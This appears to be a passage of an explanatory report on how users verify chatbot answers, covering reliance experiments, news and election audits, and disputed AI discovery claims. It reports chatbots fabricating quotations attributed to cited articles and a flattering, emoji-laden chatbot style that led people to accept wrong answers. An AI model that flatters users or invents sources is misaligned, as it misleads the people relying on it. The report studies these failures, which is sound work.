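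People who consulted another AI source, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, tended to answer more accurately, but those who did an ordinary web search did not. The choice of questions partly explains this advantage for comparing chatbots, the method that few people in the American survey favoured. For each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone who searched was likely to meet the same mistake again. They also asked GPT-4.1 repeatedly until it had produced both a right and a wrong answer, which means that a fresh attempt might avoid these errors, unlike errors that a model repeats every time. And because people chose their own way of checking, those who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways.

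Searching can mislead people outside this experiment too. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others on false news, in which searching online for more information made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

### Whether links help people who don't open them

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of adding explanations and links to AI answers. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Each person saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with clickable links and some with both. The last two columns below are averages across right and wrong answers.

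| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers right | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.4 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.5 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.7 |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links were better because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But most chatbots also give an explanation, and adding one to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%.

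People opened at least one link only 26% of the times they could. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any and 45 opened at least one every time. Participants overall opened links about as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

Links also made people more confident when they hadn't opened them. When Theta was right and gave no explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50, although people opened them only 28% of the time. If the whole increase had come from those cases, confidence in them would have had to rise by about 3.4 points, which would have passed the top of the scale unless it had started much lower than average.

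This reassurance doesn't seem to have made people more likely to accept wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 19.5% of the time without links, 24.2% when they left the links unopened and 37.0% when they opened one. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with.

Questions on which people opened a link took about one minute longer. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, 100 such checks would have produced about seven more right final answers, or one for roughly every 14 minutes of checking. That time is well spent on medical questions but not on trivia, so it makes sense to check selectively. It is hard to know which answers to check, but an informative confidence signal could help.

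Theta's links mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. Bad links may be more harmful. *Just Checking* (2025) describes a study by Li and Aral in which citations made people trust AI-generated content more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. The Theta experiment had no condition with such citations, so it can't show how unopened links to irrelevant pages would have affected decisions.

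People were also less likely to accept wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, agreeing with 70% of them compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. One explanation from Theta included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Most people still accepted that answer. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap in agreement.

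### Making checks easier

Readers given a link to a long article have to find the relevant sentence themselves. Interviewees in Warren and colleagues' study preferred excerpts that showed exactly which text supported a claim. One said she would probably skip the sources if she were in a rush.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a more precise kind of citation. Its chatbot answered questions about website visits, such as how many South African mobile users had added something to their carts, and people could click on each claim to see the data behind it. When the chatbot made occasional errors, people appeared to rate wrong claims with these citations as less accurate than wrong claims with computer code or no explanation. When it made no errors, the citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate. Both effects are in the right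 direction, but a number in a table is much easier to check than a claim about history or medicine.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a verification tool could protect people from a friendly chatbot. They told 477 people they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information, in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one false claim was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

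People trusted the more conversational version more. Yazan and colleagues found a related effect with a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. This style made people agree more with wrong answers, which indirectly affected their reliance. A pleasant manner can therefore make an error more influential even when the chatbot doesn't explicitly claim to be certain.

Liao and Sundar also varied the help people had with checking answers. Some had none, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some of those with the button could choose whether to press it, while the rest had to press it to continue. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half did so when it was optional.

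That is almost twice the rate at which Theta's users opened links. Pressing one button takes less effort than reading several web pages, but these participants also had only one answer to check. Someone who uses a chatbot all day might soon stop pressing the button. People who chose to press it may already have been suspicious, in which case some of the difference in trust existed before the check. Because every answer was false, the experiment couldn't test whether the tool would also have led people to accept correct answers.

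### Audits that count right and wrong answers

Public audits can compare thousands of AI answers, which most users can't do themselves. The EBU and the BBC published the best-known audit of news answers in October 2025. Broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in May and June that year. Their journalists assessed 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and two kinds of misplaced opinion.

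They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, which raised the overall figure considerably, but all four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. Some sourcing problems were also fabrications. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity linked to BBC articles for two quotations that appeared in neither article.

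Results also depended heavily on the question. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. AI answers about the news therefore have no single error rate, and an auditor could raise or lower the measured rate by choosing different questions.

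The BBC had done a smaller audit of the same four assistants, using answers from December 2024. Comparing only the BBC's own results gives the best indication of change over time.

| BBC evaluations | First audit (362 answers) | Second audit (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant problem of any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Significant accuracy problem | 31% | 25% |
| Significant context problem | 22% | 13% |
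| Refusals | 13 | 1 |

The fall in problems overall is more than three times its standard error if the answers are treated as independent. The fall in accuracy problems is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. Some of the earlier tests used paid products, while the later ones used free versions, and the questions also changed. The audit is therefore fairly good evidence that the answers improved, but weaker evidence that they became more accurate. The companies may have responded to the BBC's criticism, or they may have released better products for other reasons.

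By July 2026, the share of people using chatbots for news had reached 10% in a survey for the Reuters Institute, but the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Companies have since replaced the models behind those figures. More recent audits covered different services and questions, so their results can't be used to extend the BBC's comparison.

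WashU (2026) describes an audit of the summaries that Google places above its search results. Researchers ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026, and 13.7% of them produced a summary. They divided the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the web pages cited for it. About 11% of the claims lacked support in those pages or contradicted them.

That is about 13 claims per summary. If the faulty claims were scattered at random, almost four in five summaries of that length would contain at least one, but they probably cluster in certain summaries, which would make the real share lower. The audit measured whether a reader could confirm a claim by following its citations. It did not measure how often Google was right, because an unsupported claim can be true and a cited web page can be wrong.

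The cited websites were on average more credible than the ordinary search results shown beside them, so checking the list only for familiar names would have misled users. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) likewise found that chatbots that cited sources more often weren't necessarily more accurate.

A third audit covered the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that the non-profit had by then examined 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 closely contested races. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives results for the answers collected in October:

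- Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The share rises to 10.9% with misleading claims included.
- Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate.
- Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors, so a voter's risk of getting a wrong answer depended heavily on which service they used.

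The companies could answer these findings because the audit was public. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that the auditors had reached Claude partly through its interface for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The auditors replied that they had compared this route with the ordinary website and found similar results. The dispute is useful because another tester could measure whether the two routes produce different answers.

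Voters had less time to benefit from the results, which the non-profit published on 26 October, eight days before the election. The deadline to register had already passed in many states. A correction at that point could improve the answers for the next election but couldn't help people who had already missed the deadline.

### Ten Erdős problems

Auditors look for errors systematically, but most corrections start when someone recognises a particular claim as wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Erdős problems are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which have stayed open for decades.

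Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website tracking the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open when he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. The correction came within days, and Weil deleted his post.

The overconfident claim here came from a person describing the model's work. GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that a specialist had missed. Public scrutiny led to a claim about original mathematics being replaced with a more modest one about searching the literature. The correction came quickly because the claim was public and specific, and the person best placed to judge it saw it almost at once.

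### A disputed enzyme discovery

Credit was harder to settle in September 2026, when Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Reuters reported the announcement on 23 September. Later that month, *The New York Times* published *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in which a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

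The group was questioning Claude's part in the discovery, not whether the enzyme system is real. A laboratory could repeat an experiment on the enzymes, but the result wouldn't show who had thought of what. Finding that out would require the conversations with Claude and the group's earlier notes. Outsiders couldn't see either when Anthropic made its announcement, so the objection had to come from people who knew what they had told the model.

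The dispute gave readers a second account within days, which included four years of earlier work that makes the discovery look less like Claude's own. It didn't settle how much Claude had added. Scrutiny can weaken a confident claim well before anyone can say exactly what should replace it.

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that lets a computer program check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that results without such proofs could contain errors.

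Much of the checking had therefore happened before publication. Anyone with the files can rerun the Lean proofs, so readers don't have to trust the model's confidence or the company's. This is about as strong as a check on an AI answer can be. The manuscripts without formal proofs need closer reading.

The proof checker Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, and that nobody has proved it before. Lean would have accepted correct proofs of all ten Erdős problems without revealing that solutions had already been published.

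The number of manuscripts also makes them hard to check. If a specialist needed 20 hours to assess each one, all 722 would take about 14,400 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. Formal proofs remove the most tedious part of that work, but a company can still produce manuscripts faster than the few specialists in each subject can judge whether they are new or important.

### Errors that nobody else sees

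All three claims came from large companies or their staff and attracted experts who had a reason to respond. A private answer usually has one reader. If that reader accepts an error, or discovers it later and tells nobody, the error leaves no public record.

If ten mistakes have been corrected, the total number of mistakes could be twelve or twelve thousand. Auditors know how many answers they checked, so they can calculate an error rate, but they write or select the questions themselves. They rarely see the long, personal conversations in which a user has already explained a problem, received several answers and begun to trust the chatbot.

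Public notes on AI answers could tell other readers what one user discovers, but they can only be attached to answers that are public. Grok's replies on X are public, but users' notes didn't stop it from repeating its false claim about the Tehran fires. None of the experiments on links and buttons tested whether a correction written by other users changes what readers believe, and the verification tool in the health experiment is only loosely comparable to such a correction.

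Chatbots also differ from newspapers and social media posts because they write a new answer each time. In the EBU and BBC audit, Gemini told a Finnish broadcaster that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact recently spent nine months there instead of eight days. A Portuguese broadcaster asked the same question and got a very similar reply. A note attached to the Finnish answer would not have reached anyone reading the Portuguese one.
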